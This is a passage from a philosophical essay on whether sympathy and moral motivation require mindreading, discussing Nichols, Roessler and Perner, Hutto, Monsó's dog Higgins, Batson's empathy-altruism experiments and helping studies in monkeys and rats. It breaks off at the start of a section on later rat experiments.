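A defender of Nichols could answer that a statue can be a focus too. Someone who dives to save it may want nothing for himself and still show no moral concern, because a statue has no welfare. Perhaps the second alien values the man as a collector values a vase. I think this is the best defence of Nichols's intuition, but it doesn't cover every version of the case. A gardener who is sorry that her pear tree is dying in a drought knows that water is good *for the tree*, though she doesn't think it feels thirsty. An alien could think of humans in this way. It would miss much of what makes a human life go well or badly, but it would want nothing for itself.

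It also matters whether the aliens have considered whether humans have minds. If they have concluded that we don't, we naturally wonder why they bother with us. A one-year-old or a dog that has never wondered whether others have minds hasn't reached that conclusion, so an intuition about the aliens may not apply to the child or the dog.

### Reasons in place of beliefs and desires

Roessler and Perner describe a way of understanding other people that is neither full mindreading nor the mere sorting of behaviour. Suppose Max takes an umbrella when he goes out. They compare three explanations:

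- Max is taking an umbrella in order to stay dry.
- Max is taking it because he *wants* to stay dry and *believes* that an umbrella will keep him dry.
- Max is taking it because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it.

Psychologists tend to equate goals with desires, so they take the claim that Max acts "in order to" stay dry to be about what he wants and believes. Roessler and Perner propose that toddlers rely instead on the facts about rain and umbrellas. Those facts are *reasons* in the ordinary sense, considerations that count in favour of doing something. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella usually considers the weather, not her own beliefs about it. In the same way, a toddler can make sense of what Max does by looking at his situation. Roessler and Perner find some support in how toddlers respond to an adult who switches on a light with his head.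 Toddlers copy him but tend not to if his hands were busy, as though they were asking whether there was a good reason to use his head.

This bears on helping because the same facts can give a reason to more than one person. If it would be unpleasant for Max to get wet, that is a reason for him to take an umbrella, and also a reason for somebody else to lend him one or tell him that it's raining. The argument has two steps:

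1. Getting wet would be bad *for Max*. A toddler can understand that this depends on who Max is. If Max were a frog, getting wet would be pleasant for him.
2. It would therefore be bad, full stop, if Max got wet. Roessler and Perner hold that part of valuing a person is being disposed to go from "this is good for him" to "this is good".

On this view, "good for Max" is different from "good *according to* Max". Rain can be bad for Max and good for Millie, who is a frog, without the two of them disagreeing about anything. A child can grasp that rain is bad for one and good for the other without understanding that people have conflicting opinions.

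Concern for Max requires moving from "good for Max" to "good", which depends on valuing him. His worst enemy could agree that getting wet would be bad for him and still hope for a downpour, so understanding Max's reasons doesn't by itself produce concern for him. Roessler and Perner would resist separating understanding from concern so sharply. They think that understanding people through reasons and being disposed to cooperate with them depend on each other, whereas a theory of beliefs and desires is equally useful for helping people and for exploiting them, and would suit a psychopath. This seems partly right, since a child who sees why a pen is worth reaching for already sees some point in Max's getting it. But they add that whether she acts on the reason is a further question, and that a disposition to cooperate is at best a starting point for morality. A person can be kind to those they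 like and no one else. Someone who understands others through reasons may also be baffled by people whose actions make no sense to her, and so find it harder to feel for them.

Roessler and Perner's toddler still needs some understanding of minds. To think that getting wet is unpleasant, she presumably needs some idea of what discomfort is like. She also needs to see how Max can be aware of the reasons he acts on. Roessler and Perner doubt that she does this by thinking about what he believes, knows or wants, and suggest that she keeps track of his attention instead. She has learned that people respond to an interesting book, or to something another person needs, when someone draws their attention to it. She can make sense of Max's actions this way only when the facts are as she takes them to be. If he carries an umbrella because he wrongly thinks it's raining, she won't be able to understand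 why.

So if attributing discomfort counts as mindreading, Roessler and Perner's account involves a modest amount of it. It is closer to Nichols's account than to Sober and Wilson's. But Nichols's concern mechanism starts from the thought that someone *is* in distress, while Roessler and Perner's toddler could have a reason to hand Max his umbrella before he feels any rain.

They also support Nichols's intuition about the aliens better than he does. They distinguish helping a person from helping in a merely causal sense, as a pacemaker can help a heart to keep the blood moving even though a heart isn't a person. Aliens who took humans for mechanisms might be helping us only in that causal sense. But those aliens would lack the idea of someone who acts for reasons, which isn't the same as the idea of someone in distress.

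### Hutto's proposal

The philosopher Daniel Hutto (2017) argues in *Basic social cognition without mindreading* that even this much psychology may be unnecessary. He proposes that infants and some animals respond to others' attitudes without attributing to them any mental states or contents (thoughts that could be true or false). He calls this *mind minding*. For example, an infant can respond to her father's attention by turning to look at the ball he is looking at, without thinking "he sees the ball".

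On this view, the infant keeps track of her father's attention and not just the angle of his head, so she is not a behaviour reader either. Hutto borrows an argument for this from Cameron Buckner, who holds that what a creature's response is *about* depends on the need it serves. A frog detects flies by the pattern they make on its retina, but its response is about flies because flies are what it needs. Likewise, a chimpanzee follows a rival's line of gaze because what the rival sees affects what the rival will do. If chimpanzees were blind and "saw" with their hands, the direction of their eyes would not matter. Buckner takes this to favour mindreading. Hutto replies that a creature can keep track of something without having a concept of it, as an animal can avoid toxic food by its smell without any concept of a toxin.

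Lavelle has objected that an infant may grab the ball her father is reaching for, or push it towards him, depending on what she wants. If she is unaware that he has an attitude, it is unclear how she can fit her response to it. Hutto answers that she doesn't use knowledge to choose between signs. Normally developing infants are already attuned to others, and their past interactions shape how they respond. This leaves much of the explanation to be worked out, and Hutto admits that many questions remain. He claims only that mindreading should not be the default assumption.

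Hutto writes about social understanding, not concern, so he gives no reason to think that a mind minder cares about anyone. His proposal matters here because of Nichols's point about timing. The rudimentary mindreading of one-year-olds may really be mind minding, though this has not been shown. If so, children begin to show sympathy without attributing any mental states, and Sober and Wilson would have the case they need.

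### Harm that the victim does not show

Monsó's minimal moral empathy also does without mindreading, but it begins with another's visible distress. The man asleep in the smoke and Wendy show no distress, and the friend in the wingsuit looks delighted. Someone whose concern depended on catching distress from faces and cries would have none to catch from the first two, and might catch the friend's delight. Sympathy can begin earlier, in response to the smoke or the cliff edge, and it can continue when an injured person hides their distress.

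Sympathising with a person's situation requires more knowledge, because the sympathiser must recognise what is bad for whom. Otherwise she might pity Max the frog and hold an umbrella over him. A creature with no concept of a feeling could perhaps learn enough about fire, hunger and broken bones from what happens to bodies. But it could not recognise a harm like Wendy's this way, because what her husband is doing to her depends on what she believes.

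## The view that empathy with visible distress is enough

Jane sits crying on the couch. Her dog, Higgins, comes over nervously, rests his head on her lap and licks her arm. Monsó uses this scene to argue that a creature can have a moral motive without attributing mental states to anyone. She supposes that Higgins is a behaviour reader. He can't know that Jane is sad, because sadness is a mental state, but he can notice her tears, posture and smell and classify them as "distress behaviour". If her crying upsets him, and this brings him to her side, Monsó thinks his motive is moral. She calls the emotion behind it *minimal moral empathy*.

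She claims that it is possible to act from a moral motive without mindreading. Every animal that comforts another may in fact do some mindreading, and she leaves that question to the scientists who study them. She also allows that there are moral motives other than empathy. To refute her, a critic would have to show that Higgins, as she describes him, would not be acting from a moral motive.

### Two versions of the definition

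In her 2015 paper, Monsó gives four conditions that are jointly enough for minimal moral empathy:

1. The creature can detect distress behaviour in others.
2. Through a reliable mechanism, detecting this behaviour produces an emotion directed at it.
3. The emotion includes an urge to change the situation.
4. The emotion and the urge together track a relevant moral proposition, such as "This creature's distress is bad".

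The creature may detect distress by sound or smell, and it may miss some. Its emotion comes from contagion and so resembles the other's, which keeps it close to the plain sense of "empathy". But contagion can also leave a creature in a bad mood about nothing in particular, whereas Higgins is upset *that Jane is crying*.

But an emotion needs more than an object to count as empathy. When a startled bird flies off and the rest of the flock follows, the others may have caught a fear of predators. Monsó counts this fear as personal distress because it has nothing to do with how the first bird is faring.

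Higgins therefore needs both emotions and states that are about things in the world, such as beliefs. Donald Davidson and some other philosophers have denied that animals have beliefs. Monsó doesn't argue that they do, because Povinelli and his colleagues, whose scepticism about mindreading she is granting, already accept it.

The definition in Monsó's 2017 paper keeps the detection of distress and the reliable mechanism but changes the rest. It now mentions contagion explicitly, and the urge is to "engage in other-directed affiliative behaviour", meaning friendly contact such as nuzzling. It no longer requires the emotion to track a moral proposition. Monsó argues separately that the emotion does track one, and gives this as one of six reasons for calling it moral.

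The new wording is better. Under the earlier definition, the urge to change the situation could be an urge to drive Jane out of the room, and only the fourth condition could rule that out. The earlier definition also gives minimal moral empathy moral content by definition. The later one first describes the emotion in psychological terms, so a critic can accept the description and still ask why the emotion is moral.

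Neither version guarantees that the creature acts for the other's sake. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) notes that someone can want to relieve another's distress in order to reduce their own. Friendly contact doesn't prove that a creature acts for the other's sake either, because a dog may nuzzle its owner to calm itself down.

### How an emotion can track a moral claim

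Monsó takes the idea of tracking from Rowlands, who calls an emotion *morally laden* if it is about something and there is a moral claim that must be true for the emotion not to be misguided. In his example, Smith is indignant that Jones snubbed him. In Monsó's telling, Smith's indignation could go wrong in two ways. If Jones failed to notice him in a busy lobby, the indignation is *misplaced*, because it rests on a false belief about what happened. If Jones did snub him, but only after overhearing Smith criticise him behind his back, the indignation is *misguided*, because Jones did nothing wrong.

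Smith's indignation at Jones for snubbing him is misguided unless Jones was wrong to do so. This holds even if Smith never makes that judgement or puts it into words.

Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, apply this to a capuchin monkey that gets cucumber for a task while its neighbour gets a grape, and eventually hurls the cucumber at the researcher. They suppose for the sake of argument that the monkey is indignant. Its indignation would be misplaced if the neighbour had really received cucumber too, and misguided if the monkey had not done the task. The monkey doesn't need a concept of wrongness for any of this, just as a little dog can fear a big dog without judging that the big dog *ought* to be feared. Rowlands and Monsó think that people who deny emotions to animals often confuse making a judgement with tracking one.

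Suppose that Jane is crying over the end of *Titanic*. Monsó holds that Jane's distress isn't a bad thing here, so Higgins's reaction is misguided. In 2017 Monsó adds a case in which Jane is crying over a punishment she deserved, though she grants that both verdicts are arguable. Higgins would still be a moral subject in these cases, just as a person would be if they felt sorry for Jane without knowing about the film.

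Monsó says that if Jane is faking tears to tease Higgins, his emotion is misplaced because he falsely believes that Jane is displaying distress behaviour. This seems wrong for a behaviour reader, whose category covers only what someone could observe. A good imitation of sobbing has all the observable features of sobbing, so his belief would be true. It would be false only if "distress behaviour" meant behaviour *caused by* distress, and Higgins has no concept of distress. Monsó could say instead that Higgins's emotion is misguided, since Jane has no distress that could be bad. This correction doesn't undermine her account, but the mistake shows how easy it is to include the hidden feeling when describing what a behaviour reader believes.

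In the later paper, Monsó offers a reason why Higgins's emotion tracks a claim about Jane's distress in particular, even though he can't understand any such claim. Higgins experiences Jane's crying as bad, and his feeling includes an urge to comfort her. People who believe that someone's distress is bad are normally inclined to comfort them too, so the moral claim is implicit in Higgins's feeling.

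The noise of the vacuum cleaner may also distress Higgins. Monsó says that this is not a moral sensitivity, because vacuum cleaner noise, unlike distress, has no moral importance. But Higgins does not know about this difference. If the two feelings were exactly alike, it would be odd to call one of them concern merely because tears usually go with suffering. If Higgins's response to crying is concern, it must be largely because it includes an urge to comfort, which the vacuum cleaner presumably does not produce.

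### Concern or relief

Many researchers would say that Higgins is only trying to feel better. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls this "avoidance of aversive vicarious arousal". One animal finds another's distress unpleasant and stops it to end its own discomfort. De Waal suggests this may explain why monkeys went without food when getting it meant giving a companion an electric shock. Such behaviour benefits the companion but may not express any concern.

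Researchers who want to rule this out usually require the helper to understand more. Batson holds that to feel for another, "one must think one knows the other's internal state". De Waal requires some understanding of what caused the other's emotion. According to Simoneau-Gilbert, the philosopher Beth Dixon goes further and holds that praiseworthy empathy includes judging that the other's suffering is serious and undeserved, and that one could suffer in a similar way oneself.

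Monsó replies that a response can be both aversive arousal and moral concern. Higgins may well find Jane's crying unpleasant and want it to stop, but this unpleasantness may be the form his concern takes. She also points out that his feeling is about Jane's crying and that he goes to Jane even though he could run away.

The reply is right that someone can find another's distress unpleasant and still care about them. A father who hates to hear his son cry doesn't care less about him, and we would worry more about a father who didn't mind. Higgins's going to Jane is weaker evidence of concern, because licking her may just be the quickest way to stop the noise. We would need to know whether he would be equally satisfied if Jane went to cry in another room, and we can't tell that from the description of the scene.

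A definition of empathy by the philosopher Pierre Jacob helps to show what Monsó is leaving out. Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, lists its five conditions:

- Both individuals are in some emotional state.
- The two states are similar.
- The sufferer's state causes the empathiser's.
- The empathiser attributes the appropriate state to the sufferer.
- The empathiser cares about the sufferer's emotional life.

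Minimal moral empathy can meet the first three conditions. Jacob requires the empathizer to attribute a mental state, to distinguish empathy from contagion. Monsó distinguishes them by what the emotion is about, so she doesn't need this requirement. The last condition is harder for her account to meet, because a behaviour reader can't care about someone's emotional life as such. If it cares about the other individual at all, that care has to show in what it feels and does.

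### The perception-action mechanism

Higgins might also comfort Jane by a fluke, so Rowlands requires a moral subject's sensitivity to the good and bad features of situations to come from a reliable mechanism. He calls this mechanism a "moral module", without claiming that the brain has a separate part for morality.

Monsó's candidate is the *perception-action mechanism* that Stephanie Preston and de Waal proposed in 2002. When an animal perceives another's action or emotion, its brain activates its own representations of it, largely without awareness. This can produce the bodily and psychological reactions that the animal would have if it were doing or feeling the same thing. Seeing Jane cry would thus set off in Higgins some of the processes that occur when he is distressed. Preston and de Waal cited mirror neurons as support. These neurons, first found in macaques, fire both when a monkey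 performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Monsó cites some evidence that a similar system contributes to emotional contagion in humans.

At most, this mechanism explains why Higgins becomes distressed. It doesn't explain why his distress is about Jane's crying, or why he wants to lick her arm. If he only reproduced her state, he might lie down and whimper. In the later paper, Monsó says past learning or inborn tendencies could direct a creature's distress into friendly behaviour. That is plausible for a dog, but much of the reliability Rowlands asks for would then come from the dog's training or breeding rather than the perception-action mechanism.

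### Why the ants do not qualify

Monsó doesn't want to count every helpful creature as moral. Her test case is ants that free nestmates from snares. Natural selection can favour this behaviour even if the ants don't aim to help. Monsó allows that representing another's wellbeing, as Vasconcelos and colleagues require, may be enough for moral behaviour, but she looks for a less demanding requirement that still excludes the ants.

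An ant that rescues a trapped ant meets several of Monsó's conditions quite well. It reliably detects a sign of trouble, and its response benefits the trapped ant. But it probably lacks an emotion about the other ant's trouble. According to Monsó, the trapped ant's chemical signal merely *causes* the rescue. Higgins's distress comes closer to being a *reason* for what he does, because it is about Jane's crying and is what he should feel in the circumstances. We can therefore say that Higgins, unlike the ant, helps for the right reason.

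Dead ants give off oleic acid, and other ants carry away any nestmate that smells of it, even a living one that someone has sprayed with the acid. Rowlands and Monsó conclude that ants can tell the dead from the living fairly well without having a concept of death. So a reliable response alone doesn't show that a creature has a thought about what it detects, let alone a feeling.

One of the six reasons Monsó gives in 2017 does not distinguish Higgins from the ant. She says that minimal moral empathy is a stable trait that tends to relieve distress, and that some theories of virtue would call Higgins virtuous for this. But freeing trapped nestmates is also a stable trait with good effects. Another reason is that the emotion resembles what people often feel when they comfort someone, before they have had time to think that the person's distress is bad. This does separate Higgins from the ant,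 provided that dogs have such feelings and ants do not. If researchers found that ants become distressed when a nestmate is trapped, and that this distress moves them to dig, Monsó would have to reconsider the ants.

### Distress or distress behaviour

Jane's situation is bad because of how she feels, since tears are not bad in themselves. Higgins has no idea of how she feels, so he seems insensitive to what makes her situation bad.

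Monsó anticipates this objection. She agrees that the feeling is what matters, but says that Higgins is sensitive to distress itself because he reliably becomes upset around creatures in distress. He doesn't have to recognise distress as an unpleasant mental state. People can likewise be sensitive to things they don't understand. For centuries, people avoided rotten meat because of its smell, without knowing about bacteria.

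The people in the comparison were not concerned *about* bacteria, and Higgins may likewise respond reliably to distress without being concerned about it. For moral concern, it seems important that he mind something about Jane, and the reply leaves this out.

Simoneau-Gilbert makes a related criticism. She sympathises with Monsó's project but thinks Monsó's account is "both too minimal and not minimal enough". It is too minimal, she argues, because it treats empathy as directed at distress behaviour, which has no moral importance in itself. She proposes that empathy is about *another individual in a state of suffering*. In her view, an animal needs only to tell itself apart from others and recognise suffering from its bodily signs, which does not require a sophisticated theory of mind. She leaves open whether animals see suffering directly or infer it.

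Simoneau-Gilbert's proposal describes concern better, but it may undo what Monsó set out to achieve. Povinelli would count even a simple belief that another individual is suffering as mindreading, so the case for concern in animals would again depend on winning the argument with him. Simoneau-Gilbert says in a note that animals need not represent emotions *as* emotions, only distinguish them by bodily features. That avoids Povinelli's objection, but it makes the animals she describes very similar to Monsó's behaviour reader.

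Monsó could instead make Jane herself the focus of Higgins's emotion without attributing to him any thoughts about her mind. Malbois distinguishes what an emotion is about from whom it is for, so Higgins could be upset about the crying and upset for Jane. He would show this by staying with her, looking for her when she leaves the room, and not being satisfied just because the crying stops. Monsó's conditions don't explicitly require any of this, though the term "other-directed" behaviour suggests it. Adding this requirement would answer Simoneau-Gilbert's first complaint and make it less likely that Higgins only wants relief.

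The second half of Simoneau-Gilbert's criticism, that the account is not minimal enough, concerns the urge to help. She imagines four-month-old twins, Emma and Liam. Emma cries from an ear infection, and Liam watches her, grows uneasy and starts crying too. Researchers have not observed helping in infants under six months, so he probably has no urge to help. Simoneau-Gilbert still thinks that suffering along with Emma gives him access to a moral fact, the badness of her suffering. She concludes that empathy can give this access without an urge to help.

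This doesn't refute Monsó, who says only that her conditions are sufficient. The two also ask different questions. Simoneau-Gilbert asks how empathy might give a creature access to moral facts, while Monsó asks what could give it a moral motive, which has to move it to act. Liam may sense that something is bad, but nothing in the example suggests that he is moved to act on Emma's behalf.

### Does the account need moral facts?

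If Higgins's emotion tracks the claim that Jane's distress is bad, such claims must be capable of being true. Rowlands seems to accept *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. Monsó leans towards it too, but many philosophers reject it. The case for animal morality would be weaker if it depended on moral realism.

She argues that she needs to assume much less, only that some features of the world make situations better or worse and that suffering is bad, other things being equal. Most moral theories accept both claims. She also thinks her account would fit the *quasi-realism* of the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who allows people to call moral claims true while remaining sceptical about whether moral properties exist.

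The view that all moral claims are false gives no reason to treat behaviour readers differently from mindreaders. On that view, "Jane's distress is bad" is never true, so Higgins's emotion is always misguided. The same would apply to a human friend who put an arm round Jane and knew exactly how she felt.

### Seeing sadness in a face

The argument so far depends on a gap between Jane's crying, which Higgins can see, and her sadness, which he can't. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi question whether this gap exists. Zahavi draws on phenomenology, a tradition that begins from careful description of experience. He thinks other people's minds aren't always hidden from us, and that we have a more basic and immediate experience of them than inference or simulation provides. On this view, a person may simply see that a friend is grieving.

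If that is right, the contrast between reading behaviour and reading minds may be misleading. A dog that sees Jane crying might already see her distress, and there may be no real creature that sees only "behaviour" without any feeling in it. The logical problem would also be weaker, because it starts from the claim that nobody observes another's mental states.

Jacob criticises Gallagher and Zahavi in *The Direct-Perception Model of Empathy* (2011). As Zahavi presents it, his main argument is a dilemma about how behaviour relates to emotion:

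- If Jane's crying *is* her sadness, then Higgins can see her sadness by seeing her cry. But this is behaviourism, which reduces mental states to behaviour, and Jacob finds it unacceptable.
- If her crying is *not* her sadness, then seeing the one is not seeing the other.

Jacob adds that we often need to know context to identify an emotion. An expression of disgust, for example, can be hard to distinguish from one of pain. He concludes that our acquaintance with others' emotions isn't direct.

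Zahavi answers that perception can depend on context and still be direct. Only someone with the right background knowledge can see that an object is a trocar, a pointed surgical instrument, but that person does see it. A wine expert detects flavours that a novice misses, but her access to the wine is just as direct. If "direct" has to mean "independent of context", he says, the dispute is largely about words. *Direct perception and simulation*, a paper on the phenomenologist Edith Stein, argues that the direct-perception view is compatible with the account that Jacob developed with Frédérique de Vignemont, because the two give empathy different roles in understanding others.

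Zahavi's examples deal with Jacob's point about context but not with the dilemma. One possible reply is that crying is *part* of sadness, so we see the sadness by seeing part of it, as we see a house by seeing its front. That avoids behaviourism, since there is more to sadness than crying. But when Jane pretends, Higgins sees the same tears and there is no sadness behind them. A defender of direct perception has to say that Higgins sees sadness when it is real and only seems to see it when Jane pretends, although he can't tell the two cases apart.

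Monsó doesn't need to settle this. She adopts the sceptics' picture of animals to show that even a behaviour reader could be moral, and if animals can see distress directly, it should be easier for them to be concerned about it. They might still not be mindreaders in her sense. On the definition she takes from Povinelli and his colleague Derek Penn, a mindreader postulates *unobservable* inner states, and a dog that simply saw Jane's sadness would not be postulating anything. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that a creature with no access at all to other minds could care about others, because if Zahavi is right, Higgins is no longer an example of such a creature.

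### Moral subjects, not responsible agents

Monsó claims only that Higgins would be a moral subject in Rowlands's sense. Higgins deserves no praise for comforting Jane and would deserve no blame for staying in his basket. His urge to comfort her may even result from conditioning.

Responsibility takes more understanding. As Simoneau-Gilbert summarises Rowlands, a moral agent must be able to tell positive states such as happiness from negative ones such as pain, grasp moral facts, and understand both why something is right or wrong and the principles behind this. Simoneau-Gilbert doubts that these abilities mark a sharp boundary. Children acquire them gradually, and it is unclear whether a three-year-old who grasps some differences between moral rules and conventions is a moral agent. She prefers to think of moral agency as a matter of degree, and argues that some animals may be responsible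 for a limited range of actions. Monsó's argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, since it concerns only Higgins's motive.

Monsó also accepts that a behaviour reader may be unable to have some moral motives, such as the thought that an action would make someone suffer and that one should therefore not do it. Higgins may learn that Jane cries when he chews her letters and stop chewing them because he dislikes her crying. But his reason for stopping can't be that losing the letters would make her sad.

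## Whether shared distress leads to helping or to leaving

If Higgins finds Jane's crying unpleasant, he can get away from it by comforting her or by going out into the garden. Nichols builds his main argument against contagion accounts of altruism on this choice. On such an account, he says, another's cries are like bad music from a stereo. Someone who knows nothing about electronics can try the knobs and switches until the noise stops, and if that fails he can leave the room. In the same way, someone who catches a baby's distress can try one thing after another until the baby goes quiet, without thinking about what the baby feels. The argument then runs:

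1. If people help only because they have caught another's distress, they will help only when helping is easier than getting away.
2. People often help when getting away would be easier.
3. So they do not help only because they have caught another's distress.

Nichols admits that prominent defenders of the view he attacks are hard to find. His closest example is a 1981 passage in which the psychologist Martin Hoffman writes that helping is usually the best way to get rid of the source of one's distress, and that turning one's attention elsewhere also works. But the argument is also a problem for Monsó's account, because minimal moral empathy starts from contagion.

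Clark and Word's staged accident supports the second step, since nearly all participants offered help although they could have kept walking. But the study did not compare people who could leave easily with people who couldn't, and some participants might have stayed because they would have felt ashamed to walk past an unconscious man.

### Batson's escape experiments

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain how to distinguish such motives experimentally. They call a motive altruistic if its *ultimate* goal, the one a person pursues for its own sake, is to increase another's welfare, and egoistic if that goal is to increase the person's own welfare. An altruistic helper may still feel better afterwards, as long as this was a side effect and not the aim.

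We can't tell from a single act of helping which goal was ultimate if the act achieves both. Batson and Shaw compare this to having one equation with two unknowns. The solution is to change the circumstances so that the person can reach one goal without the other. In their example, Suzie is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank knows she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

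Batson's experiments gave some participants an easy way out, which played the same role as the tickets. Participants expected to watch another person, the worker, perform tasks while receiving electric shocks at irregular intervals. They thought they were seeing her on closed-circuit television, but they were watching a videotape of an accomplice. Some participants read that they would have to watch only the first two trials, and others that they would have to watch them all. After two trials, in which the worker was clearly suffering, the experimenters offered participants the chance to take over some of her remaining trials, shocks included.

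The experimenters also varied how much empathy participants were likely to feel. They showed each participant a questionnaire that the worker had supposedly filled in, with answers either much like the participant's own or very different. Earlier studies had found that people react more strongly to the suffering of those who resemble them, and express more concern. In the first of these experiments, which Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women took part, 11 in each condition. The shares who offered to take shocks for the worker were:

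| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (worker unlike the participant) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (worker like the participant) | 91% | 82% |

People who only want to stop feeling bad should leave when they easily can. Most of the low-empathy women did, but almost none of the high-empathy women did. The groups were small, and the difference between 91% and 82% is one woman, but Nichols reports that later studies found the same pattern, with high-empathy participants about equally likely to help whether or not they could easily leave. Batson attributes their help to *empathic concern*. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes this as an emotion directed at someone in need and equates it with sympathy.

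However, the experiments let participants escape only from watching. A woman who left after two trials knew that the worker would probably get more shocks. If she expected that thought to trouble her all evening, she might have taken the shocks herself to avoid it. The results are therefore strong evidence against the view that people help only to stop unpleasant sights and sounds, but weaker evidence against the view that people help only to stop feeling bad, because they could still feel bad after leaving.

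### Guilt, sadness and oneness

Helpers could also have selfish motives other than relieving shared distress, such as wanting praise or wanting to avoid guilt. In further experiments, Batson and his colleagues tested several such explanations, including fear of disapproval, guilt, shame, sadness and the wish to share the other's joy, and argued that none accounted for the results.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, acknowledge that even some defenders of egoistic explanations had found this evidence credible. They object that Batson's group had tested the explanations one at a time and in different situations. If one experiment rules out guilt and another rules out sadness, sadness could still explain the helping in the first and guilt in the second. This is a good criticism of the overall strategy, even if each experiment was sound.

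Cialdini and colleagues also offer their own explanation, suggesting that taking another person's perspective, or being close to her, makes people see more of themselves in her. They call this *oneness*. If people don't clearly separate themselves from the person they help, it is harder to say whether their help is selfish or selfless. In their first study, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing to free accommodation. They also rated their feelings and picked the pair of overlapping circles that best showed their relationship with the person.

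Empathic concern and oneness both correlated with willingness to help, at 0.45 and 0.76. But once the researchers took oneness into account, empathic concern no longer predicted helping. Oneness uniquely explained 30% of the variation in helping, and empathic concern less than 0.5%. A second study, in which the person had died and left two children without a home, had a similar result. So did a third, with 263 students, which added the minor problem of needing to make a phone call.

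These studies don't show that the women in Batson's experiment were selfish. The students only said what they *would* do, and nobody had to give up a spare room. The circles also measure something close to how near the person is to the participant, which the researchers had varied. People help their families out of duty, habit and gratitude as well as tenderness, so it is unsurprising that this measure predicts an offer of free accommodation better than a momentary feeling does.

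Calling such help egoistic is also a problem. Cialdini and colleagues say that people do not confuse their own bodies or circumstances with another's. A woman who takes in her evicted brother because she sees herself in him knows that he is the one who needs a bed. Her sense of who "we" are may explain why she cares about him in particular, but it doesn't make his welfare a means to hers. Batson doubts that people ever really merge themselves with others, "except perhaps in some mystical states", though he accepts that his hypothesis would fail if they did.

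Cialdini's data partly support Batson on the question of relief. In the first two studies, empathic concern still predicted willingness to help after the researchers controlled for personal distress and sadness. It stopped predicting this only when they also controlled for oneness.

Batson's experiments provide little evidence on the separate question of whether a helper must be able to mindread. Nichols points out that the earlier studies on similarity did not measure perspective taking. People tend to like those who share their attitudes, so the similarity result may show only that we are more willing to help people we like. The results for the low-empathy group also don't show that altruism requires perspective taking. Averaged across the studies, nearly a third of low-empathy participants helped, and others may have wanted to, but not enough to accept painful shocks. Nichols suspects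 that the gap between the low-empathy and high-empathy groups would largely disappear if helping meant returning an elderly person's books to the campus library.

### A feeling that outlasts the scene

Nichols holds that the motive to help comes from the lasting thought that someone is in distress. Monsó agrees that the cause must be able to last but denies that it has to be a thought about a mind. Higgins is upset *that Jane is crying*, and that can stay in his mind after he has gone into the garden.

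She also points out that mindreaders escape from others' suffering all the time. A man hears a tragic story on the news, and the journalist's description is enough to make him think about the victims' suffering, even if he doesn't see or hear anyone in distress. He doesn't want it to spoil his dinner, so he changes the channel and stops thinking about it. Monsó admits that the parallel is imperfect, since the man had no opportunity to help, but it shows that the thought of another's distress can fade as soon as one turns away. Whether a creature helps, mindreader or not, also depends on things like its relationship with the sufferer and whether it has something more urgent to do.

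This answers the argument as Nichols states it. A creature may have a lasting motive without being able to mindread, or lose that motive despite being able to, so whether it stays or leaves doesn't show whether it can mindread.

The reply doesn't fully explain what Higgins has in mind in the garden. If he only remembers that Jane *was* crying, he has no reason to go back and help. He needs to expect that she still is. A behaviour reader could form that expectation, because it can predict behaviour it isn't observing, but doing so is more demanding than catching a feeling. Nichols notes that people's motive to help seems to end when they think the other's distress is over. Higgins would need a counterpart to that thought, such as finding that Jane has stopped crying.

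Even a lasting feeling can fall short of concern. Suppose a man on his way to work remembers that he left a tap dripping. Although he can't hear it, the thought that it is dripping bothers him all morning, and he goes home at lunchtime to turn it off. His annoyance has an object, persists while he is away from the tap, and makes him go back when he could have stayed away, but he doesn't care about the tap. As with the noise of the vacuum cleaner, Higgins is different because he has an urge to comfort Jane, however long his feeling lasts.

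### Monkeys that went without food

Batson and Shaw doubt that many species have goals in the sense their method requires, and associate such goals with higher mammals. But researchers can vary an animal's options and see what it does, as they can with people. Most well-known animal experiments were not designed to do this.

In 1964, Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling chains. They then set up one chain so that pulling it also gave an electric shock to another monkey in full view. According to Preston and de Waal, two thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, though it brought them half as much food. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve.

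The monkeys clearly disliked something about the shocks enough to go hungry. But leaving the chain alone spared both the companion the shock and the monkey the sight of it, so the experiment can't separate concern for the companion from a wish to relieve one's own distress. The researchers could have tested this by giving the monkeys a screen to pull down before they took the food. The result also doesn't show whether the monkeys were mindreading. A monkey could learn that pulling the chain makes its companion jerk and scream, and hate that, without thinking that the companion is in pain.

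The same problem affects an experiment on rats from the same decade. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review of research on rodents and young children, describes how rats pressed a bar to help another rat that the researchers had shocked or suspended in a harness. But in 1963, Lavery and Foley found that rats also press a bar to turn off white noise. The rats in the earlier experiment may therefore have treated the other rat's squeals as just an unpleasant noise, like Nichols's bad music.

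### Rats that open doors

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published the best-known experiment on helping in rats. They shut one rat in a narrow tube with a door that opened only from the outside, and left its cagemate free in the arena around it. Over about twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions without a trapped rat. When a second tube contained chocolate, the free rats typically opened both and left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

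*Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, considers an idealised version of this case, in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before touching the chocolate, and asks whether the rat shows empathy or just a basic desire for company. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues had argued for the desire for company in 2014. The free rat may open the door to have someone to play with. Ben-Ami Bartal's rats kept opening the door when the cagemate came out into a separate area, but by then they had learned that opening it led to contact. Silberberg's group found that rats were slow to learn to open the door when there was no contact from the start.

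Later experiments count for and against this explanation:

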